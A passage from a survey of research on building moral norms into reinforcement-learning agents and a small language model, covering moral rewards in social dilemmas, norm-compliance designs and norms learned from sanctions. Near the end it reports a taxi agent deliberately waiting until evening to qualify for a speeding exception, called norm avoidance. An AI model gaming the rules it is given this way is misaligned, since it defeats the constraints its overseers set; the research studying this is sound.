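- The *equality* reward is $1 - \dfrac{\lvert r_i - r_j\rvert}{r_i + r_j}$.
- The *kindness* reward is $\xi$ if the agent cooperates, and 0 otherwise.
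- The *mixed* reward is $\beta$ times the equality reward plus $1-\beta$ times the kindness reward, with kindness rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

Tennant and colleagues set $\xi$ to 5, the highest payoff in any of the games, and $\beta$ to 0.5. Their Prisoner's Dilemma has the same payoffs as the game of the two food stores, which gives these rewards:

| What happens | Task | Utilitarian | Equality | Kindness | Mixed | Duty, if the other cooperated last round | Duty, if the other defected last round |
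|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3 | 6 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Only the agent cooperates | 1 | 5 | 0.4 | 5 | 0.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Only the other cooperates | 4 | 5 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.2 | −5 | 0 |
| Both defect | 2 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | −5 | 0 |

Cooperating earns a utilitarian agent 1 more than defecting, whatever the other agent does. Cooperating earns a kindness agent 5 more, even if the other agent raids its store every round. The mixed agent also earns more by cooperating, whatever the other agent does, but only 0.2 more against a defector.

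The equality agent does best to match the other agent's action. Its reward is 1 whether both leave the stores alone or both raid, although each agent collects 3 in the first case and 2 in the second. If the other agent acts at random, cooperating and defecting both give an average reward of 0.7, so the equality agent has no basis for learning to prefer either action until its partner starts to favour one.

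The duty reward discourages only defecting against an agent that has just cooperated. After the other agent defects, the reward is 0 whatever the agent does, so it gives no reason to forgive or retaliate.

### Who cooperated and who exploited whom

The agents were tabular Q-learners that could see both moves from the previous round. They began by acting at random and explored less and less over 10,000 rounds. Tennant and colleagues ran every pairing 100 times and recorded what the agents were doing at the end.

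They also added up three returns over the whole game: the total payoff, the equality reward, and the smaller of the two payoffs in each round. The table shows how the main pairings in the Prisoner's Dilemma behaved by the end, and what their returns would have been if they had behaved that way in all 10,000 rounds. The measured returns include the early rounds, when the agents acted mostly at random.

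| Pairing | Behaviour at the end | Collective return | Equality return | Minimum return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any two of the utilitarian, duty, kindness and mixed agents | Both cooperate in every run | 60,000 | 10,000 | 30,000 |
| One of those four with a selfish learner | The selfish learner exploits the other in every run | 50,000 | 4,000 | 10,000 |
| A selfish learner with another selfish learner or an equality agent | Both defect in every run | 40,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 |

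Four of the five moral rewards therefore led moral agents to cooperate fully with each other but gave them no protection against a selfish agent. A kindness agent cannot learn to protect itself, because it still receives its reward of 5 whenever the other agent exploits it. A utilitarian agent loses reward when its partner defects, but it would lose more by defecting in return.

The equality agent defended itself against the selfish learner by defecting too. But when two equality agents played each other, both ended up defecting in half of the runs, and equality agents exploited the more cooperative types in 15–20% of runs. As a result, the equality reward produced less equality than the other moral rewards. The exploitation reflected unfinished learning. When Tennant and colleagues extended training to 50,000 rounds, equality agents stopped exploiting their partners and cooperated in every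 run.

The duty agent's results are harder to explain. Against a fixed opponent that always defected, it defected in about half of the runs, as expected of an agent with no reason to prefer either action. Against a selfish learner, which also ended up always defecting, it cooperated every time. The reward is the same in both cases, so something else in the learning process must have caused the difference.

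When equality and kindness had equal weights, the mixed agent behaved almost exactly like the kindness agent. It began to defend itself only when Tennant and colleagues raised the weight on equality, $\beta$, above 0.8, and by then it behaved like a pure equality agent, so mixing the two rewards did not combine their strengths. The rewards in the Prisoner's Dilemma suggest a lower threshold, since defecting against a constant defector becomes the better reply once $\beta$ exceeds 0.625. But a partner that is still exploring cooperates some of the time, which makes cooperation look better. If it cooperates in 30% of rounds, the threshold rises to about 0.81.

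Selfish agents have less reason to defect in the other two games. In the *Volunteer's Dilemma*, which has the same payoff ordering as the Hawk–Dove game, mutual defection is the worst outcome for both agents. In the *Stag Hunt*, an agent does best when both cooperate, and has reason to defect only if it expects the other to defect.

| | Both cooperate | One defects (defector, cooperator) | Both defect | Runs in which a selfish learner and a utilitarian, duty, kindness or mixed agent both cooperated |
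|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 3, 3 | 4, 1 | 2, 2 | None |
| Volunteer's Dilemma | 4, 4 | 5, 2 | 1, 1 | Over 40% |
| Stag Hunt | 5, 5 | 4, 1 | 2, 2 | Over 55% |

The four cooperative types always cooperated with one another in these games too. Equality agents still had trouble cooperating with each other, and both defected in 40% of runs in the Volunteer's Dilemma and 48% in the Stag Hunt.

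Agents also learned more easily from rewards for acts. When Tennant and colleagues fixed exploration at 5% from the start, pairs of utilitarian agents and pairs of equality agents got stuck on whatever they had tried early, and each of the four possible outcomes occurred in about a quarter of runs. Duty and kindness agents still learned to cooperate. A kindness agent's reward depends only on its own action, so it can find the best policy without learning anything about its partner.

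### Choosing partners in a mixed population

Agents in those experiments could not leave a bad partner. Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024), in *Dynamics of Moral Behavior in Heterogeneous Populations of Learning Agents*, let agents choose their partners. In each of 30,000 episodes, every agent in a population of 16 saw the others' most recent moves, picked a partner and played one round of a Prisoner's Dilemma. Mutual cooperation earned 3 each and mutual defection 1 each, while a lone defector earned 4 and its partner 0.

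The populations included selfish learners, four of the moral types (all but the mixed agent) and four antisocial types with opposite rewards, such as an aggressive agent that received a reward of 5 for every defection. Each population had eight agents of one type and one of each of the others.

Cooperation reached about 70% where utilitarian or kindness agents were the majority, but only about 60% where duty agents were. The duty agents mostly chose antisocial partners, because they could not betray a cooperator if they never played with one. These partners then exploited them. All agents acted at random in 5% of their games, so even a duty agent that otherwise always cooperated would defect in 2.5% of them. The average penalty for these defections would be $0.025 \times 5 = 0.125$ per game with a cooperative partner and zero with a partner that always defected.

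Duty agents earned the lowest task reward of any type, although their moral reward was high in many populations. Aggressive agents and agents that tried to minimise the total payoff did especially well when duty agents were the majority. Tennant and colleagues conclude that a narrowly defined norm can lead agents to sabotage themselves and harm the whole population.

The selfish learner cooperated in nearly half of its games when most of the population were equality agents. In most other populations it defected almost all the time, and even among utilitarian agents its rate of cooperation eventually fell to 10%. Tennant and colleagues attribute the difference to the equality agents' own behaviour, since those agents cooperated about half of the time, but that is probably not the whole explanation. Defecting raises a selfish agent's payoff by 1 in any single game, so cooperating can benefit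 it only if it leads to better treatment later. Equality agents could provide that incentive because they try to match their partners, whereas utilitarian and kindness agents cooperate with everyone.

The same majority also produced the most equal payoffs of any population, but largely through mutual defection.

### Moral rewards for language models

Language models often abandon the moral option when it lowers their payoff. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) found this in repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas and public goods games, even when the prompt gave the situation an explicit moral context.

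Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, tried to change such behaviour with moral rewards. They trained Gemma2-2b-it, a small open model with about two billion parameters, on the Prisoner's Dilemma from their population study. They gave the model the payoffs and the previous round's moves without naming the game, and told it to choose whichever of two actions, "action1" or "action2", would earn the most points. When the moral rewards favoured the other action, they therefore trained the model to act against its instructions.

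The researchers used four kinds of reward, with a penalty of 6 for any answer that was not one of the two actions. In the main experiments the opponent played Tit for Tat, which copies the other player's last move.

| Reward | What the model learned |
|---|---|
| Its own payoff | To defect |
| Duty: −3 for defecting after the other cooperated | Almost never to defect against a cooperator, and to cooperate in general |
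| Utilitarian: the sum of both payoffs | To cooperate |
| Its own payoff plus the duty penalty | To avoid defecting against a cooperator, while cooperating and defecting about equally often overall |

In further runs, Tennant and colleagues trained the model on its own payoff for 500 episodes and then on a moral reward for another 500. The model partly unlearned its selfish strategy during training, and in later tests it behaved much like models trained only on the moral reward.

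The researchers tested whether the training carried over to four other games with new action names, against an opponent that moved at random. The duty-trained model almost never defected in any of them when the opponent had just cooperated, though it mostly defected after the opponent defected.

The utilitarian model cooperated regardless of the payoffs, so in some games it failed to maximise the players' total payoff. In one game, each player gets 4 if both defect, 1 if both cooperate and nothing if their actions differ. Against a random opponent, defecting produces an average total of 4 and cooperating only 1, but the model still cooperated. It had learned which action maximised the total in the training game, but not how to work out which action would do so in a new one.

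The models' behaviour apparently depended on the names and positions of the actions as well as on the payoffs, so some of the carry-over may not have been moral. When Tennant and colleagues swapped the meanings of the original action names, so that "action2" now meant cooperating, the model trained on its own payoff appeared very moral and the morally trained models appeared worse. Reversing both the rows and the columns of the payoff table had a similar effect.

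The models did cope with a version that described the payoffs in sentences, but their choices became closer to random when the prompt gave no numbers and asked, for example, whether to clean a shared flat or wait for a flatmate to do it. The morally trained models still tended to cooperate, and the selfish one to defect. This is some evidence of a general change in behaviour, but it comes from one small model.

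Later work has rewarded the reasoning behind a choice. *MoralReason* (2025) reports that such training raised a model's score for deontological reasoning on unfamiliar dilemmas by 0.45, to 0.657. Utilitarian training also carried over, but virtue ethics was harder to teach. *Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?* (2026) compares rewarding actions with rewarding reasoning in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The first method adds a moral reward for the action to the task reward, and the second adds another language model's score for the reasoning. The researchers had not checked those scores against human moral judgments.

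Researchers can also train a model to make moral choices without using a reward. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) calculates what a selfish agent and a moral agent would each choose in a sequential Prisoner's Dilemma, then fine-tunes GPT-4o to imitate those choices.

### Combining several moral theories

A designer who is unsure which moral theory is right could add several moral rewards together, but the result would depend on their scales. In the earlier example of the hungry agent and the loaf, the theft earns a utilitarian reward of +4. Adding a duty penalty of −5 makes the sum −1, so the agent leaves the loaf alone. Measuring well-being in units half as large would change nothing of moral importance, but it would raise the utilitarian reward to +8 and the sum to +3, so the agent would take the loaf.

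Voting is one way around this problem. Philosophers disagree about which moral theory is correct, so in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2020), Ecoffet and Lehman propose agents that divide their confidence among several theories. These agents settle conflicts by a vote, so that no theory wins simply because its numbers are larger. Ecoffet and Lehman demonstrated the idea in grid worlds based on trolley problems, where an agent can save several people from a runaway trolley by diverting it towards someone else. They argue that such agents can reach intuitively reasonable compromises between theories.

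*Combining Normative Ethics Principles to Learn Prosocial Behaviour* (Woodgate and Ajmeri, 2025) presents PriENE, a method that avoids the problem of scale more simply. After each action, the agent checks whether total well-being, the well-being of the worst-off agent and equality have each improved, worsened or stayed the same. Each measure represents an ethical principle and gives a positive, negative or neutral signal. The agent averages the three signals and adds the result to its task reward, which represents a fourth principle, egoism.

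The signals record only the direction of a change. Suppose each signal has a size of 1, and an action changes three agents' well-being from (4, 4, 4) to (12, 2, 1). The total rises, but the minimum and equality fall, so the average signal is −1/3. It would still be −1/3 if the first agent ended up with 1200 instead of 12.

Woodgate and Ajmeri tested PriENE in a berry-gathering world where each agent could collect only one colour of berry and some colours were more plentiful. Agents could eat berries or throw them to one another. The table gives averages over 1000 episodes of up to 200 steps.

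| Measure | Egoism | Utilitarian | Maximin | Egalitarian | PriENE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inequality (Gini) | 0.43 | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.38 | 0.37 |
| Fewest berries held by any agent | 2.06 | 1.96 | 2.09 | 3.23 | 2.81 |
| Most berries held by any agent | 35.48 | 42.90 | 37.95 | 29.28 | 35.00 |
| Total berries | 69.12 | 77.14 | 79.51 | 65.82 | 78.64 |
| Episode length | 95.08 | 100.55 | 106.20 | 94.83 | 106.85 |

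PriENE agents had the lowest inequality and came second on the minimum, behind the egalitarian agents, and on total berries, behind the maximin agents. They had a higher total than the utilitarian agents, which were meant to raise the total, and a higher minimum than the maximin agents, which were meant to raise the minimum. This makes PriENE a good compromise. Woodgate and Ajmeri call the results preliminary and report only averages. A difference of 0.01 in inequality could easily be due to chance.

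Another option is to keep each moral theory's judgments separate during planning. *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (Kolker, Fraga Pereira and colleagues, 2025) does this for a question about ownership, whether to steal insulin for someone who needs it. Its algorithm builds on philosopher Sven-Ove Hansson's hypothetical retrospection, a procedure that judges a choice by how it would look in hindsight from each of its possible outcomes. The algorithm can therefore assess benefits under one theory and duties under another without first converting both into a single reward.

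### Whether a deontological reward is a duty

Deontological ethics, which Tennant and colleagues trace to Immanuel Kant, judges an act by whether it conforms to a rule, whatever its consequences. The duty reward fits that description in what it measures, because the penalty depends on the agent's act and the partner's previous move, regardless of who gains. A similar penalty for taking another agent's coins would apply even when the theft made returns more equal, so it could protect a rich owner where the fairness terms could not.

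The name fits the agent's decisions less well. A moral constraint would forbid a violation whatever it prevented, but a reinforcement learner tries to keep its discounted total of penalties low, so it will break the rule once to avoid breaking it more often later. At $\gamma = 0.9$, a violation now adds a penalty of 5, while violations in each of the next two rounds would add $5 \times (0.9 + 0.81) = 8.55$. If the agent had to choose between these, it would commit the violation now.

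The duty agents' choice of partners is more ambiguous. The rule against betraying cooperators does not require agents to seek them out, so agents that chose defectors did not break it. But someone who accepted the rule out of concern for cooperators would hardly avoid them to keep from breaking it. The agents treated cooperators as a source of possible penalties because the reward contained nothing else about them.

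The duty and kindness rewards also differ less than their names suggest. Subtracting 5 from the kindness reward in every round gives 0 for cooperating and −5 for defecting. In a game of fixed length, this doesn't change which policy is best, so the kindness reward is equivalent to an unconditional duty to cooperate. Tennant and colleagues classify duty as an external norm and kindness as an internal virtue, but neither formula specifies where the motive comes from.

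Most of these agents also had nothing to gain by breaking the rule, since they did not learn from their own payoffs. Of the rewards above, only the language model's combined reward created a temptation to break it. Defecting against a cooperator raised that model's payoff by 1 in a single round but also brought a penalty of 3, which outweighed the gain.

In their first study, Tennant and colleagues describe the rewards as "very simplified forms of ethical systems" and a starting point for more complex designs. They do not claim to have built a Kantian agent. Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2023) defend the general approach in *Hybrid Approaches for Moral Value Alignment in AI Agents*. They accept that social dilemma games are "stark simplifications of reality", but argue that the games capture the structure of many everyday situations. In their view, fixed rules are hard to write for every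 case and can contradict one another, while learning only from human feedback leaves the intended values unstated. With a moral reward, designers specify the principle explicitly and the agent learns how to act on it.

That is a reasonable defence of the method, and it doesn't depend on the agent treating the rule as binding. There is also a practical argument for duty rewards. Tennant and colleagues point out in their work on language models that a utilitarian reward requires knowing, or at least reliably estimating, what both agents received, whereas their duty reward requires only a memory of the other agent's last move. A duty not to take what others own would also require a record of who owns what.

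## Norms kept apart from the task reward

The game of the two food stores showed that a penalty subtracted from the task reward stops deterring an agent once the temptation is large enough. The agent weighs the penalty against what it would gain. Suppose taking another agent's apple is worth 10 to a learner. If each theft carries a penalty of 8, the learner takes the apple. A penalty of 12 prevents that theft, but the learner will still take a larger apple worth 15. A moral constraint would forbid the theft however much the apple was worth.

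*What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* treats this as a reason not to mix violations with the task reward. If rewards have no upper limit, no penalty is certain to be large enough. Multiplying the reward by zero after a violation also fails, because it would raise a negative reward and add no penalty for a second violation. The duty agents of Tennant and colleagues avoided the problem by ignoring their own payoffs, but an agent with no task reward has no reason to gather apples. Several designs keep the task reward and represent the norm separately.

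### A second reward for violations

Neufeld (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance*, gives the agent two reward functions and a separate set of Q-values for each. One is the task reward. The other, the *non-compliance function*, is a fixed negative number $p$ when an action breaks a norm:

$$R_N(s,a) = \begin{cases} p & \text{if the norms forbid } a \text{ in state } s \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

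A separate program checks whether the norms forbid the action. It translates the state and the rules into logical formulas, and a theorem prover derives what follows from them. This lets the designer state norms in general terms. In Neufeld's version of the arcade game Pac-Man, the player must be benevolent. Other rules specify that eating a person is not benevolent and that eating a blue ghost counts as eating a person. From these the prover derives that Pac-Man must not eat blue ghosts. An ownership norm could take the same form, with one rule requiring the agent to respect property and others defining what counts as property and what counts as taking it.

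The agent must still combine its two values to choose an action. It can use a weighted sum, $Q_{\text{task}} + w\,Q_N$, or strict priority. Under strict priority, the agent first keeps only the actions with the fewest expected violations, then picks the one with the highest task value. It therefore won't steal an apple, however valuable, if it can avoid the theft.

Neufeld proves that the size of $p$ does not affect which policies are ethical, meaning that they minimise expected violations. Doubling $p$ doubles every policy's total penalty, so the policies keep the same ranking. Under strict priority, the size of $p$ therefore does not affect the agent's choice. It does under a weighted sum, where each violation lowers the agent's total by $w$ times the size of $p$. If $p = -1$, a weight of 12 deters theft of the ordinary apple but not of the larger one.

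Neufeld tested both methods on a small grid with one ghost, which Pac-Man could eat for 200 points after swallowing a power pellet. The same theorem prover can also filter out forbidden actions during play. The table gives averages over 1000 games played after 9000 training games. Strict priority and the weighted sum led to the same policy, so they share a row.

| Agent | Games won | Score | Ghosts eaten per game |
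|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 68.5% | 441.71 | 0.851 |
| Two rewards | 82.0% | 433.74 | 0.142 |
| Task reward only, with filter | 46.6% | 25.22 | 0 |
| Two rewards, with filter | 86.3% | 448.23 | 0.001 |

The second reward prevented five sixths of the violations. Adding the filter removed nearly all of the rest, and the agent won slightly more often, so it could apparently have avoided most of them. Neufeld's proofs concern optimal policies, and training had evidently not quite produced one.

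The filter alone has a different weakness. It blocks a forbidden act at the last moment, but the agent has not learned to plan around the prohibition. Neufeld compares this to a car that drives up to a private road and has to turn back. An agent that has also learned from the second reward would choose a permitted route from the start.

### How large the weight must be

Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues proved in 2021 that, for a single agent, a large enough weight always exists if at least one policy is ethical, and Neufeld builds on this result. With such a weight, any policy that maximises the weighted sum also minimises violations and earns as much task reward as it can while doing so.

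In *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour* (MORL is multi-objective reinforcement learning), Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan summarise how to find the smallest such weight using an algorithm called convex hull value iteration. Suppose a learner earns 20 from its own trees and could also steal an apple worth 10, one worth 15, or both. With a penalty of 1 per theft and no discounting, its options are as follows.

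| Policy | Task return | Thefts | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steal neither | 20 | 0 | $20$ |
| Steal the ordinary apple | 30 | 1 | $30 - w$ |
| Steal the large apple | 35 | 1 | $35 - w$ |
| Steal both | 45 | 2 | $45 - 2w$ |

Stealing both apples is best for the learner if $w$ is below 10, stealing only the large one is best between 10 and 15, and stealing neither is best above 15. Stealing only the ordinary apple is never best, so the algorithm can discard that policy. It keeps the other three because each is best at some weight, and the designer chooses a weight above the last switching point, 15.

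The weight is still a finite penalty, but it is higher than the value of anything the agent could steal in the model. A weight of 16 would not protect an apple worth 20 that appeared later and was not included in the model.

With several learners, the value of breaking a norm also depends on what the others do. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues addressed this in their 2020 paper on *sequential moral dilemmas*. These are Markov games in which all the agents could behave ethically but at least one Nash equilibrium is unethical. The designer adds penalties for breaking norms and rewards for praiseworthy acts, and makes them large enough to satisfy

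$$\min_{\text{others}} V^i(\text{best ethical reply}) \;>\; \max_{\text{others}} V^i(\text{best unethical policy})$$

for every agent $i$. Each agent must do better by acting ethically, even when the others' behaviour makes that as costly as possible, than it could by acting unethically in the most favourable circumstances. An unethical policy is then never a best response, so every equilibrium is ethical. The condition is stricter than it needs to be, which makes it simpler to check, but checking it can still take a great deal of computing in larger games.

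Their test was the *public civility game*, in which two agents walk to their destinations and one finds garbage in its way. It can shove the garbage aside, even if this hits the other agent, or push it to a wastebasket. The table shows the average task returns, with the row agent's first.

| | Other is civil | Other is uncivil |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent is civil** | 5.30, 5.30 | 4.37, 6.38 |
| **Agent is uncivil** | 6.38, 4.37 | 5.45, 5.45 |

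An agent gets a higher return by being uncivil whatever the other agent does, as it would by defecting in the Prisoner's Dilemma. But this is not a social dilemma in the usual sense, because both agents also get higher returns when both are uncivil than when both are civil. Their combined return is 10.90 when both are uncivil and 10.60 when both are civil. A utilitarian reward that added up these returns would therefore favour incivility too, so the reason to be civil has to come from outside the task reward.

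Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues set a penalty of 10 for throwing garbage at the other agent and a reward of 10 for putting it in the wastebasket. They trained ordinary Q-learners for 3000 episodes and repeated each experiment 300 times.

| What the agents learned from | Steps to destination | Episodes in which an agent got hurt | Episodes in which garbage ended up in a wastebasket |
|---|---|---|---|
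| Task reward | 3.68 | 63% | 13% |
| Task reward and penalty | 4.05 | 0% | 45% |
| Task reward, penalty and reward for tidying | 4.08 | 0% | 100% |

The penalty ended the violence, but the agents tidied up reliably only when they also earned a reward for it. Similarly, a penalty for theft would give an agent no reason to return an apple that someone else had dropped.

### Restraining bolts and duties after a violation

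Some norms depend on what has already happened. An agent breaks the rule "before nightfall, return what you took" only if it took something earlier, which the current state may not show. A *restraining bolt* adds a memory of such events. Giuseppe De Giacomo and colleagues introduced it in 2019 and named it after a device that controls droids in *Star Wars*. The designer writes each rule in a temporal logic, a formal language with terms such as "until" and "eventually". A program turns the rule into a small automaton that tracks the relevant events, and the automaton's state becomes part of the agent's state.

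For the rule about returning things, the automaton could start in the state "nothing owed". It moves to "apple owed" when the agent takes an apple and back when the agent returns it. If night falls before the agent returns the apple, the automaton records a violation and resets so that it can detect another. For a rule that the agent must obey continuously, the automaton goes back only one step, so each further moment of violation also counts.

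The original restraining bolts rewarded agents for satisfying rules, which causes a problem when a rule is conditional. AIhub's *#IJCAI2025 distinguished paper* (2025) gives the example of a rule that cars must stop if pedestrians are at a crossing. Logically, a car satisfies this rule whenever there are no pedestrians, so an agent rewarded each time could collect more reward by prolonging its trip. Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan (2024), in *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts*, instead use *normative restraining bolts*, which penalise violations, so an agent gains nothing from waiting while a norm does not apply.

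Because each rule has its own penalty, the bolts can also express *contrary-to-duty obligations*, duties that arise only after an agent has broken another rule. Suppose the penalty is 12 for stealing and 20 for not returning what one stole. An agent that has already taken the apple worth 15 cannot undo the first penalty. From then on, it gets $15 - 20 = -5$ if it keeps the apple and 0 if it returns it, so it returns it. The second penalty also deters the theft, because stealing and keeping the apple now yields $-17$ overall. The duty to return things still matters for an agent that normally obeys, since it may steal while exploring or by accident.

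Neufeld's 2022 design could not handle such duties. Suppose an agent can leave an apple alone, take it and pay, or take it without paying. The first rule requires the agent to leave the apple, and the second requires it to pay if it takes the apple. Both ways of taking the apple break the first rule, so the prover assigns them the same penalty and the agent has no reason to pay.

Designers had to find the penalties for normative restraining bolts by trial and error. In the paper on MORL, Neufeld and colleagues introduced *ordered* normative restraining bolts, which make each norm a separate objective with its own Q-values. The designer ranks the norms, and an algorithm adapted from Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues computes the weights. The designer can later suspend a norm by setting its weight to zero.

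Without a ranking, the guarantee requires that the norms never conflict, meaning that every state offers at least one action that is best for all of them. The paper proves that some policy then minimises the discounted number of violations of each norm. Because later violations count for less, this policy may not have the fewest violations. At $\gamma = 0.9$, two violations seven steps away together count for 0.96, slightly less than one violation now. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* advises against discounting violations when episodes have a fixed end.

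When norms conflict, the agent follows the higher-ranked one. AIhub describes a test in which an agent had to stay out of dangerous areas and reach a market by a deadline, with the deadline ranked higher. The agent broke the lower norm only as far as the higher one required. It crossed one dangerous area because it would otherwise have been stuck at the start, but later took a safe route even though a second dangerous crossing would have let it collect more resources.

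### Searching only among permitted policies

Makarova and Abbas (2025), in *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, do not give violations a numerical cost at all. The designer states the norm as a formula with a required probability, for example that the agent will get home without stealing an apple with a probability of at least 0.99. The algorithm then looks for the policy with the highest return among those that meet the requirement:

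1. Start with a policy that meets the requirement.
2. In each state, work out how likely the agent is to satisfy the rule if it takes a given action and then follows the current policy.
3. Discard the actions for which this probability is too low.
4. Switch to the remaining action with the highest expected return, if that improves on the current one.
5. Repeat until no state's action changes.

The algorithm discards theft before it uses the apple's value in step 4, so a more valuable apple cannot change the outcome.

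This protection ends if the agent reaches a state from which it can no longer satisfy the rule, because the algorithm then allows every action. Suppose the state marks an agent as a thief for the rest of the day once it has stolen something. The rule about getting home without stealing would not stop it from stealing again, and the designer would need a separate rule for thieves.

Makarova and Abbas prove that the final policy satisfies the norm and that no permitted change in a single state would improve it. A better policy may still exist if reaching it requires changes in several states at once. This happened in a six-state model of a robot that had to have at least a 0.85 probability of reaching a goal without entering a hazard. Letting the algorithm sometimes pick a permitted action at random helped, but at the best setting only 42 of 100 runs found the best policy.

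The two test models were small enough for Makarova and Abbas to find the best policies by checking every possibility, so the tests do not show how well the algorithm would work on larger problems. The method also does not address conflicts between norms.

### Exceptions that an agent can exploit

Most norms have exceptions, and people disagree about them. The 2026 thesis *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* presents π-NoCCHIO, a system that gives each interested party an *avatar*, a stored model of the arguments that party would make. In the main example, a self-driving taxi must not stop on the road. The taxi company's avatar supplies the argument that taxis may stop to pick people up, and the law-enforcement avatar supplies the counterargument that there is a parking spot nearby. The program represents these arguments as a graph of attacks and counterattacks to work out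 whether the prohibition survives. In this example it does, so stopping would be a violation.

The agent learns separate values for rewards and violations and gives strict priority to avoiding violations. The thesis illustrates its choice with these values:

| Action | Expected reward | Expected violations |
|---|---|---|
| Stop on the road | 100 | 1 |
| Drive to the parking spot at 30 km/h | 40 | 0 |
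| Drive to the parking spot at 50 km/h | 60 | 0 |
| Drive to the parking spot at 70 km/h, over the speed limit | 80 | 1 |

The taxi drives at 50 km/h. If the designer had instead subtracted 30 for each violation, stopping on the road would have been worth 70, and the taxi would have stopped.

In a simulated town, a taxi trained this way earned 77 out of a possible 79 without breaking any rules. In a variant of the town, it earned the maximum, but partly by exploiting an exception that allowed it to speed if its customer was late. It waited until evening, when the customer counted as late, and then drove fast. The thesis calls this *norm avoidance*. Agents could avoid ownership norms in the same way. If a rule allowed starving agents to take food, an agent might let itself starve so that it could raid a full store.

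The thesis proposes that the agent also track whether it caused the exception. The agent is responsible if another available action would have made the exception less likely. In the simplest version, the agent first minimises violations, then minimises its use of exceptions it caused, and only then maximises reward. The taxi would then have a reason not to wait for evening.

This could be too harsh on an agent that brings about an exception for a good reason. In one of the thesis's examples, an agent may buy electricity from the national grid only if it has drawn less than its optimal share from a common pool. It could draw less just to qualify for the exception, or to leave some for its neighbours. A more lenient version excuses the agent if it brought about the exception while pursuing another goal by permitted means.

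### When strict rules leave nothing to do

Strict priority can stop an agent from acting at all. When Neufeld used a larger maze with two ghosts, the strict-priority agent stayed where it started because it had no chance of breaking the rule there. The agent that used a weighted sum won 91.9% of its games and ate about 0.03 ghosts per game, compared with about 1.7 for an agent that learned from the task reward alone.

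A filter can also leave the agent with no permitted action, for example when Pac-Man is trapped between two ghosts that he must not eat. Neufeld's filter then selects the action that breaks the rules least. An agent that has learned from violations can sometimes avoid the trap.

In *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL*, Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler (2026) describe a similar problem with ranked norms. If every action carries some risk of breaking the most important norm, an agent that follows the ranking strictly will ignore its task and all the lesser norms to reduce that risk even slightly. They therefore let a large improvement on a lesser norm outweigh a slight loss on a more important one. π-NoCCHIO has an optional tolerance margin for the same reason. When the margin allowed one violation, the taxi took a forbidden short cut across the pavement to earn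 more. Such changes let the agent pursue its other goals again, but they also bring back trade-offs that strict priority was meant to rule out.

The guarantees are also hard to extend to larger problems. The algorithm that computes weights for ordered bolts works only with a fairly small number of states and actions. For agents with neural networks, Neufeld and colleagues instead try different penalties and keep those that lead to acceptable behaviour. This is practical, but penalties that worked in the trials may be too low to outweigh incentives that the trials didn't include.

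All these designs also need people to write the rules and agents that can perceive what the rules refer to. In the larger maze, Neufeld gave Pac-Man permission to eat blue ghosts but not orange ones. The agent ignored the permission because its value estimates used the number of nearby ghosts, not their colour. Once Neufeld gave it separate information about each colour, it ate 0.813 blue ghosts and 0.020 orange ones per game. An agent that cannot tell whose apple it is looking at would have the same difficulty with a rule against theft.

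Writing down every exception is also a lot of work, and companies may not want to reveal all their arguments. π-NoCCHIO needs the avatars only during training, so the designer can remove them before anyone uses the agent. An algorithm in the thesis extracts exceptions from records of behaviour, but someone still has to supply the norm.

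## Norms learned from sanctions, instruction and observed behaviour

In the designs of the last section, the designer specified the norm before the agents started learning. People learn many norms by seeing what others punish, listening when somebody tells them off, and noticing that nobody does a certain thing even though it would benefit them. An agent that can learn this way does not need a designer who knows the local rules in advance, but it will learn whatever rules its group has, including useless and harmful ones.

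### Learning what the group punishes

Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021), in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, built agents that learn a norm from one another's punishments. Each agent can punish others nearby by firing a beam at them. Whenever one agent has another within range, the whole group learns what the first agent saw and whether it fired. Not firing counts as approval. The agents never see one another's rewards, which companies may want to keep private and people could not publish.

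Each agent uses these records to train a *classifier*, a neural network that estimates the probability $\Psi$ that the group would punish the agent in view. It then receives a moral reward for punishing as the group would:

$$\Omega = \begin{cases} +\alpha & \text{if it punishes and } \Psi \ge 0.5 \\ -\beta & \text{if it punishes and } \Psi < 0.5 \\ 0 & \text{if it does not punish} \end{cases}$$

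In the main experiments, $\beta$ was twice $\alpha$. Suppose the classifier gives a probability of 0.7 for an agent that eats without working and 0.2 for one that works. An agent then earns $\alpha$ for firing at the idler and loses $\beta$ for firing at the worker.

The formula includes no particular act, so the group determines the content of the norm. The formula doesn't reward obedience either. Agents learn to obey to avoid being hit. The first hit freezes the target for 25 steps, and a second soon afterwards reduces its reward by 10 and removes it from the game for another 25 steps. The moral reward does give agents a reason to do their share of the punishing, which the punishers in Flentge and colleagues' simulation lacked.

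Vinitsky and colleagues tested these agents in two games. In *Allelopathic Harvest*, 16 agents can replant berry patches in red, green or blue, and each colour grows faster the more of the field it covers. Half of the agents get twice as much reward from red berries as from the others, and the other half get twice as much from green. All the agents gain if one colour dominates, but the two halves benefit most from different colours, and each agent has an incentive to eat rather than plant. The other game is a version of Cleanup with two kinds of pollution, in which apples grow faster the more the agents concentrate on cleaning up one kind. In both games an agent's colour shows what work it did last, and agents that have been eating tend to turn grey.

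Groups with the classifier collected more reward in both games than groups of the same learners without it. In Allelopathic Harvest, the leading colour came to cover more than half of the field on average. Agents with the classifier punished about as often as those without it in Allelopathic Harvest and more often in the cleaning game, so the improvement must have come from a change in whom they punished. They became more likely to fire at free riders and at agents who planted a minority colour.

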